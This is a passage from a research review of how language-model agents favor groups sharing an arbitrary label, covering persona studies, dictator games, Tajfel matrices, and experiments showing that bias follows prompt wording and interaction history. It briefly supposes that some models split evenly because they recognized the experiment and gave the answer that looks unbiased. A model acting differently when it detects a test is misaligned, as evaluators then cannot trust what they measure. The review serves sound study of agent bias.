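The gaps are large even in points, but telling the same stories in the third person shrank each by at least 40%. The wording of the persona mattered even more. One prompt that required strict adherence to the persona increased the nationality gap to about 74 points, while the average prediction across all pairs fell from 44 to 21. This result is unlikely to reflect how most people see foreigners. The smaller Llama may have confused its persona with the "I" of the story and given a low number when the two identities conflicted. Researchers could check this by asking it who is speaking in each story.

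Hou and colleagues acknowledge that predicting emotions is also an indirect measure of empathy. Someone can recognize that a stranger is very sad without caring, or care a lot while underestimating the sadness.

### The model's bias or a portrayal of people

If real Republicans dislike Democrats, a model that accurately imitates a Republican should express some dislike too. But the dislike it expresses could also be a caricature, or come from a bias that the model adds whatever identity it has. Comparing a model with and without a persona, which is mainly what Dong, Prama, Hou and their colleagues did, can't distinguish these explanations. None of them asked people who matched the personas to do the same tasks.

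Some of their results suggest that the models were portraying the identities they were given. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its reasons, one of its answers as a Republican began "Many Republicans hold the view that", as if it were describing Republicans rather than speaking as one. In Hou and colleagues' nationality test, the lowest prediction came from the smaller Llama when its persona was Palestinian and the person in the story was Israeli. Predictions were also low for a Ukrainian persona and a Russian storyteller. The model was evidently using information about real conflicts, though its predictions may still be inaccurate.

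Models may also caricature the identities they are given. When GPT-4o was given a Democratic identity, its average agreement with Democratic statements was 2.84 out of 3, with a standard deviation of only 0.38. The statements cover taxes, marijuana, counterterrorism and several other issues, so actual Democrats would probably agree less uniformly.

The most direct evidence comes from a study that did use matched human data. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from individual respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large US voter survey. A persona included the respondent's demographics, ideology, party, vote and main political concerns, together with lists of people and groups that the respondent loved or hated. Before letting the personas interact, the researchers asked each one to rate both parties from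 0 to 100. They could then compare the gap between the ratings with the gap in the respondents' own answers:

warmth gap = rating of own party − rating of the other party

The full personas gave polarized answers before any interaction. On a simulated Twitter, they then split almost completely by party. When the researchers removed a few explicitly partisan statements from the personas, ties between the parties came close to the level in real Twitter networks, even though the personas still included the respondent's ideology and main political concerns. So polarization depends heavily on a few lines of the prompt. The real networks are only a rough benchmark, however, because they consisted of legislators and of users who followed politicians.

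The way the researchers wrote the personas may explain some of the polarization. Following earlier studies, they turned any rating of 10 or below into "You hate" and any rating of 90 or above into "You love". A respondent who gave the National Rifle Association a 10 might rarely think about it, but the model answered every question as someone who hates it. Michailidis and colleagues suggest this is a general problem with personas built from surveys, because surveys record people's positions on an issue but not necessarily how much they care about it.

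A model can match people on one average and still portray them inaccurately. Michailidis and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bisbee and colleagues, who also gave models personas based on this survey. The models' average answers resembled people's, but within subgroups the models were more partisan. Personas that matched people on party ratings could also fail to match them on other questions.

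*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) sets a harder test, based on three surveys of how American partisans see each other. For example, people in these surveys overestimated the other party's willingness to subvert democratic rules, so an accurate persona should overestimate it by the same amount. The paper compares the size of the effect in personas and people, and also measures how far one group's whole distribution of answers would have to shift to match the other's. Comparing distributions matters because a model that gives nearly identical answers every time can have the same average as a divided population.

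Researchers could also ask a model to predict how a typical Republican would answer, then compare the prediction with the answers it gives when told "You are a Republican". If the two matched, the persona would probably add nothing beyond how the model already represents Republicans. Researchers would still need human data to check whether that representation was accurate.

Current evidence suggests that most persona effects are portrayals whose accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. A group with no known members to imitate, such as one defined by a meaningless label, would be a better test for a bias of the model's own. Favoritism toward that group couldn't come from a stereotype of its members, although the model might still be imitating how people in general treat their own side.

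## Does an arbitrary group label make an agent favor its own side?

An arbitrary label such as "Blue team" often makes a language-model agent favor its own side, but how much depends on the model and the task. Agents tend to favor their group most when they divide points between two others and cannot keep any themselves. When they can keep points, the gap between what the two recipients get is usually much smaller. Three recent models show almost no gap in either case.

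### Dictator games from 2024

In *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) used dictator games to test group identity. The results below come from the October 2024 revision of the paper, which they first posted in December 2023. They tested eight models, all now old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, four versions of Meta's Llama and two models from Mistral.

The model chose between two ways to allocate points to itself and a partner. In one game, it could take 400 points and give the partner 200, or take 200 and give the partner 600. Each amount was 0, 200, 400 or 600 points, which allows 240 different games, excluding those whose two options are identical.

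Before each game, the prompt placed the model and its partner in the same group or in different groups, based on the color each had drawn from an envelope, which of two painters each preferred, their hometowns, or their schools. The first two methods come from minimal group experiments on people. With each method, each model played every game five times with an in-group partner and five times with an out-group partner, for a total of 9,600 plays.

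Leng and Yuan then used a regression to estimate how much weight a model gave to several motives, including its own payoff and the total paid to both players. The part that matters most here is:

choice = … + β × total + γ × (in-group partner × total)

"Choice" is +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. "Total" is +1 if the first option pays the two players more combined and −1 if it pays them less. "In-group partner" is 1 if the partner belongs to the same group and 0 otherwise. The coefficient γ therefore measures how much more the total affects the choice when the partner is in the same group. It was 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.40 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

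These coefficients are easier to read as probabilities. If the first option went from having the smaller total payoff to having the larger one, with the other motives held fixed, GPT-4's probability of choosing it would rise by 19 percentage points more with an in-group partner than with an out-group partner. For Llama 3 70B, the difference would be 40 points. Both models also gave much less weight to their own payoff when the partner was in their group. Llama 2 70B and the smaller Llama 3 had smaller effects, and the other four models had no substantial ones.

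The models' own points were at stake in these games, so favoring their own group could leave them with fewer points. But a shared hometown or school is a meaningful connection, and the main estimates combine all four grouping methods. They don't show how much of the effect would remain if the groups differed only by a color from an envelope. They also lack a neutral baseline, such as a partner with no group.

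Separately, Leng and Yuan varied the stated value of 100 points from one cent to $10,000 for three of the models. The models' general preferences hardly changed. Stakes stated in a prompt evidently don't affect a model the way stakes affect a person, who would probably think harder about giving away $10,000 than one cent.

Messi Lee's 2026 preprint, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI*, came closer to Tajfel's design. According to Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups before a single allocation in which the decider gave up nothing, and the agents favored their in-group. Chen also cites Lee's results as consistent with a stronger bias among members of a smaller group.

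### Sixty-four students and thirteen columns

Wang and colleagues used Tajfel's matrices as well as his groups. Their 64 agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each agent to Group A or Group B and told it in the prompt that it was a numbered student in that group. The agent then chose one of a matrix's 13 columns to set the payoffs of two other students. When the two came from different groups, the top row always held the payoffs of the student in the agent's own group, and column 1 was best for that student.

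The three matrices differed in how many points the out-group lost for each point the in-group gained. Each pair of payoffs in the table lists the in-group member's points first.

| Out-group loss per in-group point gained | Column 1 pays | Column 7 pays | Mean column, one from each group | Mean column, two in-group members | Mean column, two out-group members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 12 / −21 | 0 / 0 | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 |
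| 1 point | 18 / 6 | 12 / 12 | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 |
| Half a point | 19 / −14 | −2 / −2 | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 |

When both students belonged to the same group, the average choice was close to the even split in column 7. With one student from each group, it moved toward column 1 by a statistically significant amount in all three matrices.

In the one-for-one matrix, column 7 is an even split, and each column to its left gives the in-group member one more point and the out-group member one fewer. The agents' mean choice was column 4.17, so on average the in-group member received about 14.8 points and the out-group member about 9.2, a lead of 5.7. Tajfel's participants put their own group ahead by less than one point on the matrix described earlier, but they had to reduce their own group's payment to get any lead, whereas these agents could increase it.

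The agents moved furthest from the even split when the out-group lost only half a point for each point the in-group gained, and least when it lost two. If they had mainly wanted to hurt the out-group, they should have moved furthest in the two-for-one matrix, where a typical step toward column 1 takes four points from the out-group member and gives the in-group member only two. So the pattern looks more like in-group favoritism than hostility. The agents still favored the in-group in the two-for-one matrix, though. Their mean choice fell between columns 4 and 5, both of which took more from the out-group member than they gave the in-group member.

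The result for the half-point matrix may be somewhat inflated. Its two payoffs add up to 5 in columns 1 and 13, at the two ends, but to −4 in column 7. An agent could therefore choose column 1 partly because its total is higher, and use the group label only to choose between the two ends. Differences in the total can't explain the shift in the one-for-one matrix, where the total is the same in nearly every column.

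A preference for the top row is also an unlikely explanation, because it would have appeared when both students belonged to the same group, and it did not. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the one-for-one matrix, the agents' choices moved toward the other end, as expected if they were following the group label.

Other features of the experiment make it harder to attribute the whole effect to the label. The agents were told in the prompt that their own final outcome depended on how others allocated points to them, so an agent may favor its group because it expects favoritism in return, as Yamagishi proposed for people. The agents also wrote reflections after each trial and kept them in memory, and their choices became more biased over time. The averages in the table therefore include any bias that these memories added to the label's effect.

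The student role may have mattered too. One agent gave 19 points to a student in its own group and −14 to a student in the other, explaining, "I want to support my own group member the most." It also called the in-group student "my classmate", although all the students attended the same school. When the same agent divided points between two in-group members or two out-group members, it chose the even split and said it was being fair. A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused its choice, but this one is consistent with a model playing a loyal student.

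Wang and colleagues go further and call the bias an implicit and intrinsic tendency that models absorb from human writing, and they expect it to be hard to remove. Results from one model are limited evidence for this, especially as the bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was human.

### Isolating the label

In a single-author preprint from October 2026, Chen tried to isolate the label's effect in fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the tests use societies of eight agents, all running on the same model. Each society has two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold or Circle and Square, and the names and members change from one society to the next.

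In each of ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and the results go into the logs of the agents involved. Each agent then makes a series of one-shot decisions about two other agents. Each decision is a separate call to the model, so the agent has no memory of its earlier decisions. The tests come in matched pairs that differ in only one respect.

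To measure the label's effect, Chen withholds the log and shows the agent the same two peers twice, once with their group labels and once without. Favoritism is the number of points the agent gives to the in-group member minus the number it gives to the out-group member. The label effect, which the paper calls the "cue effect", is then a difference between two conditions:

label effect = favoritism with labels shown − favoritism with labels hidden

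With the labels and the log both hidden, the agent can't tell which peer is on its side, so its favoritism should average about zero. Subtracting this baseline removes anything else that might affect the choice, such as a preference for the name that comes first. Restoring the log would show how much a history of interaction adds. Chen argues that earlier simulations did not separate the effect of this history from the effect of the label, including the 500-turn simulation that Lee (2026) ran with and without visible labels in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*.

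The task has two versions. In the first, the agent divides ten points between the two peers, and the prompt includes the line "Points go to them; you receive nothing either way." In the second, the agent can also keep some or all of the points.

For GPT-4.1 mini, the label effect was 6.23 points in the costless task (95% confidence interval 5.27 to 7.19). If favoritism was zero with the labels hidden, the in-group member received about 8.1 of the ten points and the out-group member about 1.9. The model still favored its own group in the costly task, but the label effect was 4.39 points smaller, at 1.84 (1.41 to 2.27).

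The other models varied widely:

| Model | Label effect, costless task | Label effect, costly task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.72 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

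Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when they could not keep any points for themselves, and all twelve had a smaller one when they could. Their median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. GPT-5.6 Terra gave nearly all ten points to its own side when it could keep none, but its label effect fell by more than seven points when it could keep some. GPT-4o mini, which Wang and colleagues used, had one of the smaller effects when it could keep none, so other models might show a larger shift on Wang and colleagues' matrices.

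Each figure in the table comes from only eight societies. The small sample matters less for the label effect than for the effects of history, because each society has eight agents, and agents without a log decide independently. More societies would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't show whether the result depends on how the prompt describes the task.

### Fewer points to divide

Chen describes the large label effect as mostly an artifact of the task in which giving points to peers takes none from the agent. But part of the drop in the other task, where the agent can keep points for itself, occurs because any points it keeps leave fewer to divide between the two peers. The gap between what they receive will therefore shrink even if the agent is just as partial as before.

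In one of the paper's follow-up tests, agents could keep points for themselves. They kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If they gave away the other six with that gap, the in-group member received about 4.3 and the out-group member about 1.7. The in-group member therefore got about 72% of the points given away, although Chen says the agents divided them almost evenly. When agents could not keep points, the label effect was 6.23, which puts the in-group member's share at 81%.

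If the agents had still given 81% to their own side, the gap on six points would have been about 3.7. About 2.5 points of the drop from 6.2 to 2.6 would then come from having less to give away, and only about 1.1 from dividing it more evenly. This estimate is rough because the figures come from separate runs and the number of points kept is approximate. It still suggests that the label has a larger effect on how agents divide what they give away than the results from the runs where they kept some points would indicate alone.

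The same problem affects comparisons between models. Agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model. A model that keeps 8.7 points can't have a gap of more than 1.3, even if it gives everything else to its own side. Another model could have a larger gap just because it gives away more points. Comparing the in-group's share of the points given would avoid this, although the share becomes unreliable for a model that gives almost nothing.

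The better measure depends on the question. The gap in points measures how much an agent will give up to put its group ahead, while the share measures how fairly it divides what it gives away between the two recipients. A bias in the share would matter for an agent that assigns jobs or computing time on someone else's behalf. Such an agent usually has nothing to keep for itself, so the task in which giving takes nothing from the agent is the more realistic test.

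It is also unclear how much a cost affects a model's choices. Chen varied the number of coins GPT-4.1 mini could divide, from 4 to 100, and the effects per ten coins stayed about the same. Similarly, Leng and Yuan had found earlier that the dollar value of points made little difference. The option to keep points may change the model's choice mainly because it turns a question about two groups into a question about sharing.

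### One sentence in the prompt

Chen also changed the costless prompt one phrase at a time to find what produced the label effect, using 72 calls for each version. With the original prompt, the agent gave all ten points to one peer in 54–58% of cases. This suggests that the average split of about 8 to 2 combines many 10-to-0 choices with many near-even ones.

When Chen deleted only the sentence saying that the agent would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell to 25%. The deletion didn't change any payoff, since the agent still could not keep points, and the two peers were still in different groups. So some of the large effect found when the agent had no points at stake came from telling the agent that it had none.

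When the prompt also allowed the agent to keep points, the all-or-nothing splits disappeared. The effect of this second change is harder to interpret because an agent that keeps even one point cannot give all ten to its own side.

Chen suggests that a free choice between two peers encourages the model to act out its group membership. The deleted sentence may strengthen this effect because it makes the task look like a psychology experiment, or because the model takes it to mean that it need only consider the two groups. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers could try to do so by asking the model, in a separate call, what it thinks the task is testing, and checking whether the prompts it identifies as psychology experiments also produce more favoritism.

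In the earlier study, Wang and colleagues told their agents that they would not receive any points in the trial and that the points affected only the two students, so their result may also depend partly on a similar reminder. Rerunning the experiment without it would be an easy check.

Larger changes in wording also affected the results. Chen ran both tasks on all fifteen OpenAI models with four prompts: the original, a version in plain prose, a compressed list of facts, and a version that used "team" instead of "group". The costless label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across the prompts. With "team", GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra reached the maximum of ten points. People often use "team" for groups whose members are supposed to help one another, so a model could reasonably take the word as a hint to help its own group.

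The costly label effect was more stable. It stayed small for every model and prompt, varying by 1.2 points for the typical model. That variation is still quite large compared with an effect of about 2 points, and the effect was probably stable partly because agents had a limited number of points left to divide. In the tests on GPT-4.1 mini, the number of agents and groups made no difference to the label effect.

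Chen also ran societies in which some groups were visibly richer than others. Without a history, 11 of the 15 models gave the poorer of two strangers 1.1 to 2.1 points more. The pattern was not statistically reliable across all the models, but it suggests that a group label affects how many points a model gives away about as much as knowing which recipient is poorer does.

### Models with almost no label effect

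GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all had costless label effects of 0.00. Their costly label effects were 0.01 for Astra, 0.42 for Sonnet 5.5 and −0.08 for Opus 5.5. Astra gave each peer five points in 590 of its 592 replies in societies where the agents had played the rounds themselves, and Sonnet 5.5 split the points evenly from the first round.

Capability alone doesn't explain this. Among the models from 2024, Leng and Yuan found the clearest group effects in the two most capable. In Chen's tests of OpenAI models, the costless effect was small for GPT-4.1 nano and very large for GPT-5.4, but absent for Astra, which is more capable than either. Among the Claude models, the smaller Haiku 4.5 favored its group, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not.

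The models may have split evenly because their developers trained them to treat people equally. They may also have recognized the experiment and given the answer that looks unbiased. Or they may simply divide things in half whenever a prompt allows it, which would make the result less reassuring because many real decisions have no halfway option. Researchers could test this last explanation in Chen's societies by making the agent give a single item to one of two peers, one from each group. If Astra chose its own side much more than half the time, it would have a preference that the even splits did not show.

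Astra and Sonnet 5.5 favor their own group after reading a scripted history in which each group favors itself, so their even splits depend partly on what they have seen others do.

### Is the bias intrinsic?

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Wang and colleagues' claim. If favoring one's own side were a fixed tendency that models absorb from human writing, it should not depend so much on a sentence that leaves the payoffs unchanged. It should also appear in Astra, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which were presumably also trained on a great deal of human writing. Later training could have removed it from those models, but then it is easier to eliminate than the claim suggests.

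A weaker version is more plausible. Many models may learn from human writing that people help their own group, and then follow that pattern when a prompt gives them little other information. This would explain why the label matters most when the agent has no history, no other information about its peers and nothing to keep for itself, and why small changes to the prompt have large effects. Calling this behavior "intrinsic" is misleading because it suggests the model would behave the same way in other situations.

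Chen errs in the other direction by attributing the label effect mostly to tasks in which models give up nothing to favor their own side. All twelve OpenAI models with large effects in those tasks still favored their own side when they could keep points for themselves, by 1.3 to 4.4 points. The paper also wrongly says that the decider gave up nothing in every published minimal-group study of language models, including Leng and Yuan's dictator games. Models in those games often had to give up their own points to help the partner. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B still favored in-group partners, though some of these partners shared a school or a hometown with the model and not just a color.

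The two 2026 papers also can't be compared directly, because they used different allocation tasks and prompts and share only one model, GPT-4o mini. Chen tested only three models from outside OpenAI, so it is unclear how common the label effect is among other developers' models. The most useful next experiment would give the 13-column matrices to all eighteen models, with and without the reminder that the agent receives nothing. It should also include peers who belong to no group, because neither study has the neutral baseline needed to distinguish favoritism from hostility.

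## Why do agents that have interacted favor their group?

Many agents favor their group much more after interacting with its members. The best evidence suggests that they repeat behavior they have seen and return good treatment from peers. When an experimenter rewrote the agents' history to show their own group favoring the other side, the agents favored the other side too, which a fixed loyalty to the group can't explain. It is harder to tell whether agents follow their group's example or return favors, because the main experiments mostly change the group's example and the favors agents receive at the same time.

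### Five hundred turns

Lee's preprint from May 2026 reports 360 simulations, each with 20 agents in two groups of ten called Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions. "Trust" in this study is a running score between 0 and 1 that the program computed from these actions. Each agent held a score for every peer, starting at 0.5, and could see its own scores in the prompt. A compliment raised the actor's trust in the partner by 0.15, cooperation by 0.20 and an alliance offer by 0.10. Criticism lowered it by 0.15, gossip lowered it by 0.05, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. The three friendly actions also raised the partner's trust in the actor.

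The simulations had three conditions. Agents could not see which group their partners belonged to in the first, but they could in the other two. The third added scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Lee ran each condition 20 times with each of six instruction-tuned models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

Lee measured the result in three ways:

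- Trust bias is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other group.
- Action homophily is the average change in trust from an action toward an in-group partner, minus the average change from an action toward an out-group partner.
- Network assortativity measures clustering. Lee linked two agents if their trust in each other averaged at least 0.6, then measured how far the links stayed within groups.

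| Model | Action homophily, labels visible | Trust bias, labels visible | Trust bias, scarcity | Clustering, labels hidden | Clustering, labels visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.062 | −0.053 | 0.093 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.021 | 0.046 | 0.043 | −0.070 | 0.083 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.013 | −0.048 | −0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.009 | −0.048 | −0.021 |
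| Gemma 2 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.031 | −0.049 | −0.006 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.000 | −0.052 | −0.042 |

When labels were visible, all six models treated in-group partners better. Llama complimented them about 12 percentage points more often than out-group partners, who got more neutral replies. Qwen3 had the largest gap and was neutral toward out-group partners 30 points more often. No model criticized or gossiped more when it could see the labels, so the bias consisted of being less friendly to out-group partners.

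When Lee hid the labels, the trust bias was close to zero in every model. Lee compares this to the finding that people discriminate only when they are thinking about a group membership. But an agent can't favor its group without knowing who belongs to it, so this result mainly confirms that the simulation doesn't create a bias by itself.

In an evenly divided society of 20, each agent has nine possible partners in its own group and ten in the other, so random links would give a clustering score of about −0.05. All six models clustered more than that, though OLMo barely did. Lee treats only scores above zero as a sign of segregation, which is too high a threshold, and only Qwen3 and Falcon exceeded it.

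Scarcity did not significantly increase the trust bias in any model, which fits poorly with Sherif's view that competition for resources drives group conflict. But the test was weak for half the models. Llama, Gemma and Mistral rarely cooperated or offered alliances under any condition, so the limit on those actions barely restricted them.

Lee also warns that the usual audits would miss this bias because they count only total compliments and criticisms. Those totals would not reveal it, but comparing the number of compliments each group received would, and that comparison is a standard fairness check.

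### How much of this comes from interacting?

Over 500 turns, each agent acts only about 25 times, and each pair of agents meets only two or three times. The final trust bias is largely a sum of small differences in how agents treated each other at each meeting, and it would grow even if the agents ignored everything that had happened before.

One example from Lee's logs suggests that the label alone can produce the difference. A Qwen3 agent in the Kappa group met a Tilon agent on one turn and a Kappa agent on the next. It greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent, though its trust in both was still 0.50. Testing for an effect of history would require checking whether such differences were larger late in the simulation than at the start.

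Lee's main prompt displayed group labels up to 21 times per turn. When Lee reduced this to two, the agent's own label and its partner's, the models kept between 34% and 80% of the trust bias.

Lee also tested a prompt telling agents that sticking together could give their group an advantage. Four of the six models had smaller effects with this prompt than with the neutral one. Lee concludes that the agents weren't just following an implied instruction to favor their side, but this doesn't really follow, because the explicit prompt made Llama, Mistral and Gemma give compliments on 98–99% of turns, leaving almost no room to treat the groups differently.

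Lee logged the models' stated reasons and found that between 7% and 31% of them mentioned a group name when the labels were visible. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral reply by saying that the two agents were "from rival groups". The neutral prompt didn't mention rivalry, so the idea evidently came from the model.

### A theory of trust and opinion

In an October 2026 preprint, *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues work out how a small bias at each meeting between agents could in principle reorganize a whole population. They cite Lee's study of such a bias under its later title, *Language model agents show in-group trust bias invisible to standard behavioural audits*.

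Their agents are much simpler than language models. Each one holds yes-or-no opinions on a set of issues and an estimate of how reliable every other agent is. At each step, one agent hears another's opinion on an issue. Let *a* be the probability that the message is right, judging by the listener's own opinion, and *u* the probability that the speaker is unreliable. The listener then expected to hear this message with probability

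*Z* = *a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)

The first term covers a reliable speaker with a correct message, and the second covers an unreliable speaker with a wrong one. *Z* is low when the message is surprising, as when a trusted peer disagrees with the listener. The listener then revises both its opinion and its trust in the peer, and makes the larger change to whichever it was less sure of.

Caticha and colleagues add group bias by shifting how much the listener seems to agree with the message, upward if the two agents share a label and downward if they don't. Suppose the listener thinks a message has a 30% chance of being right and its speaker has an 80% chance of being reliable. With a moderate bias (0.5 on the model's scale), the listener treats that 30% as 49% if the speaker is in its group and 15% if not. Its trust in an in-group speaker then hardly changes, while its trust in an out-group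 speaker falls more than twice as much as it would without the bias.

In simulations of 100 such agents, the outcome depended on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it:

| Bias | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None, or very few biased agents | Two opposed camps form, but they don't follow the labels |
| In favor of the in-group, and common | The camps follow the labels in both trust and opinion |
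| Strong, but with many unbiased agents | Trust follows the labels, but opinions don't |
| In favor of the out-group, and common | Agents distrust their own group, and no stable camps form |

These agents polarize even without group bias, because agreement builds trust and trust makes further agreement more likely. Group bias determines whether they split along group labels.

Caticha and colleagues then tested whether a language model revises its opinions and trust in the same way. In one experiment, the model read six records from a fictional archive and judged which of two invented entities they favored. The researchers measured how much contrary evidence it took to reverse that judgment, with and without a conclusion from an analyst whose past accuracy was stated. The analyst's conclusion changed the amount needed in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In the other experiment,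 they asked the model to assess a speaker's reliability, both before and after the speaker agreed or disagreed with it. The assessment changed in the predicted direction in 86.0% of 712 measurements.

These tests support the rule for how a single model updates its beliefs. They did not include group labels or a population of language-model agents, so the four outcomes remain predictions. Caticha and colleagues say the first next step is to test them in such populations. The theory also treats an agent's group bias as a fixed number, but experiments in which agents see different histories suggest that it isn't.

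### What ten rounds of history add

Agents that have interacted might favor their group because they become attached to it, copy what they have seen others do, or recognize a famous experiment and reproduce its result. Chen compared these explanations using the same small societies as in the test of bare labels.

After ten rounds, agents divide points with or without the log of past allocations. The history effect compares the two decisions, with the labels visible in both:

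history effect = favoritism with the log − favoritism without the log

When GPT-4.1 mini agents could keep points for themselves, the history effect was 3.77 points out of ten (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 4.59), about twice the label effect. The history effect was statistically positive in 13 of 15 OpenAI models and between about 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of them. It was usually much smaller when agents could not keep points.

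Chen concludes that history becomes the main source of favoritism once a decision has a cost. But adding the history effect to the label effect gives a somewhat different picture. The sum is the agent's total favoritism, measured against its choices with neither a label nor a log:

| Model | Costless, label only | Costless, label and history | Costly, label only | Costly, label and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
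| GPT-4o mini | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

For most of these models, history raises favoritism in the costly task to roughly where it was in the costless one. A likely reason is that history makes agents more generous, which widens the gap in points even if they divide their gifts in the same proportions. With a log, all but two of the OpenAI models kept 2.8 points or less, which is less than any model kept without one. Greater generosity probably explains much of history's effect on GPT-4.1 mini, since ten rounds added only 0.4 points to its favoritism when it had nothing to keep. It can't explain the effect on o3,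 whose favoritism more than doubled in the costless task.

In some models, the effect also grows with the length of the history. Chen gave agents histories of 0, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. The effect reached its maximum after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Terra and after five in GPT-5.4, and it was still rising at 10 to 20 rounds in GPT-4.1 and o3. It stayed flat at every length in GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and GPT-6 Astra.

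In smaller models, the history effect depends on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect from 3.77 to −0.10 in GPT-4.1 mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 in GPT-4o. In the nine stronger models, it stayed above 2 points with all four wordings, so Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for those models.

### Strangers and aliases

To test whether agents favor their group only because particular members were kind to them, Chen introduced two strangers, one from each group, in a single line at the end of the log. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect toward these strangers was 3.49 points, almost as large as toward familiar peers, and the effect carried over to strangers in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. Since neither stranger had interacted with anyone, the agents can't have been repaying them for past kindness. They must have used the group label to extend what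 they learned from familiar peers to the strangers.

Chen also hid the labels in the final decision but left the peers' names visible. Even then, many agents favored their own group, but the log still recorded which group each peer belonged to, so this result doesn't show that the bias lasts without labels. When Chen hid the labels and also gave the two candidates new names, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. It dropped by 5.9 points in GPT-4.1 and by 10 in GPT-5.6 Luna. With the labels visible, new names changed favoritism by at most 1.4 points in any model.

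So the agents had simply remembered who was on which side. This corrects a possible misreading, but it is little evidence about attachment, because even a very loyal person couldn't favor fellow members they couldn't recognize. Chen attributes the mistaken reading to Lee, but in the May version of Lee's paper the bias disappeared when the labels were removed. The audits that Lee criticized had a separate problem, which was that they missed who received each action.

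### Rewriting the history

The most informative experiment replaced the ten real rounds with scripts. In the polarized script, each group favors itself. In the egalitarian script, everyone splits the points evenly. In the reversed script, the agent's own group favors the other group. A fourth script keeps the groups polarized except for the two candidates. The in-group candidate gave the agent only 0 to 2 points out of ten each time, and the out-group candidate gave it 8 to 10.

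The agents then divided ten points and could keep some. They saw the candidates' names without group labels. A negative number means the agent favored the out-group candidate.

| Model | Polarized | Egalitarian | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
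| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All 18 models, including three from Anthropic, favored the out-group after the reversed script. None favored its own group by more than 1.6 points after the egalitarian script. These results are strong evidence against a fixed attachment to their own group.

Agents might still have a weaker attachment to their own side alongside the effect of the script. If so, they should favor their own side after the polarized script by more than they favor the other side after the reversed one. Averaging the two scores gives a rough measure of any such preference. The average is about half a point toward the in-group for GPT-4.1 mini, zero for Terra, and about half a point toward the out-group for Astra.

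These results also explain why Astra appeared unbiased in the live societies. It split the points evenly in the first round, so every agent's log showed even splits, and the agents kept splitting evenly. But when a scripted log showed only other agents' polarized choices, Astra favored its own group by 4.96 points, compared with 0.23 points when the log showed only its own. A society of Astra agents would therefore probably stay fair if it started without a log, but might not if it started with a log of biased choices.

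After seeing its group favor the other side, Claude Opus 5.5 did the same, but it barely followed when it saw its group favor itself. It also repaid a generous outsider by 4.02 points. Chen suggests that Opus has a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. The results fit that explanation, though they can't show where the reluctance comes from. Copying can't be the whole explanation, since a model that only copied would follow its group equally in both cases.

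### Following an example or returning a favor

Chen describes the agents' behavior as conformity to what they have watched their group do, although they had mostly watched how the group treated them. Chen's program adds each allocation only to the logs of the agents involved, which gives an agent about 30 entries after ten rounds. Ten of these would be its own choices, and the other 20 or so would be allocations in which it was one of the agents receiving points.

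This makes it hard to separate conformity from reciprocity. If each group favors itself, the agent's own group has been more generous to it, so an agent that only returned favors would prefer its own group. In the reversed script, its own group has given it the smaller share, so the same agent would give less to its own group. Conformity predicts the same direction in both cases.

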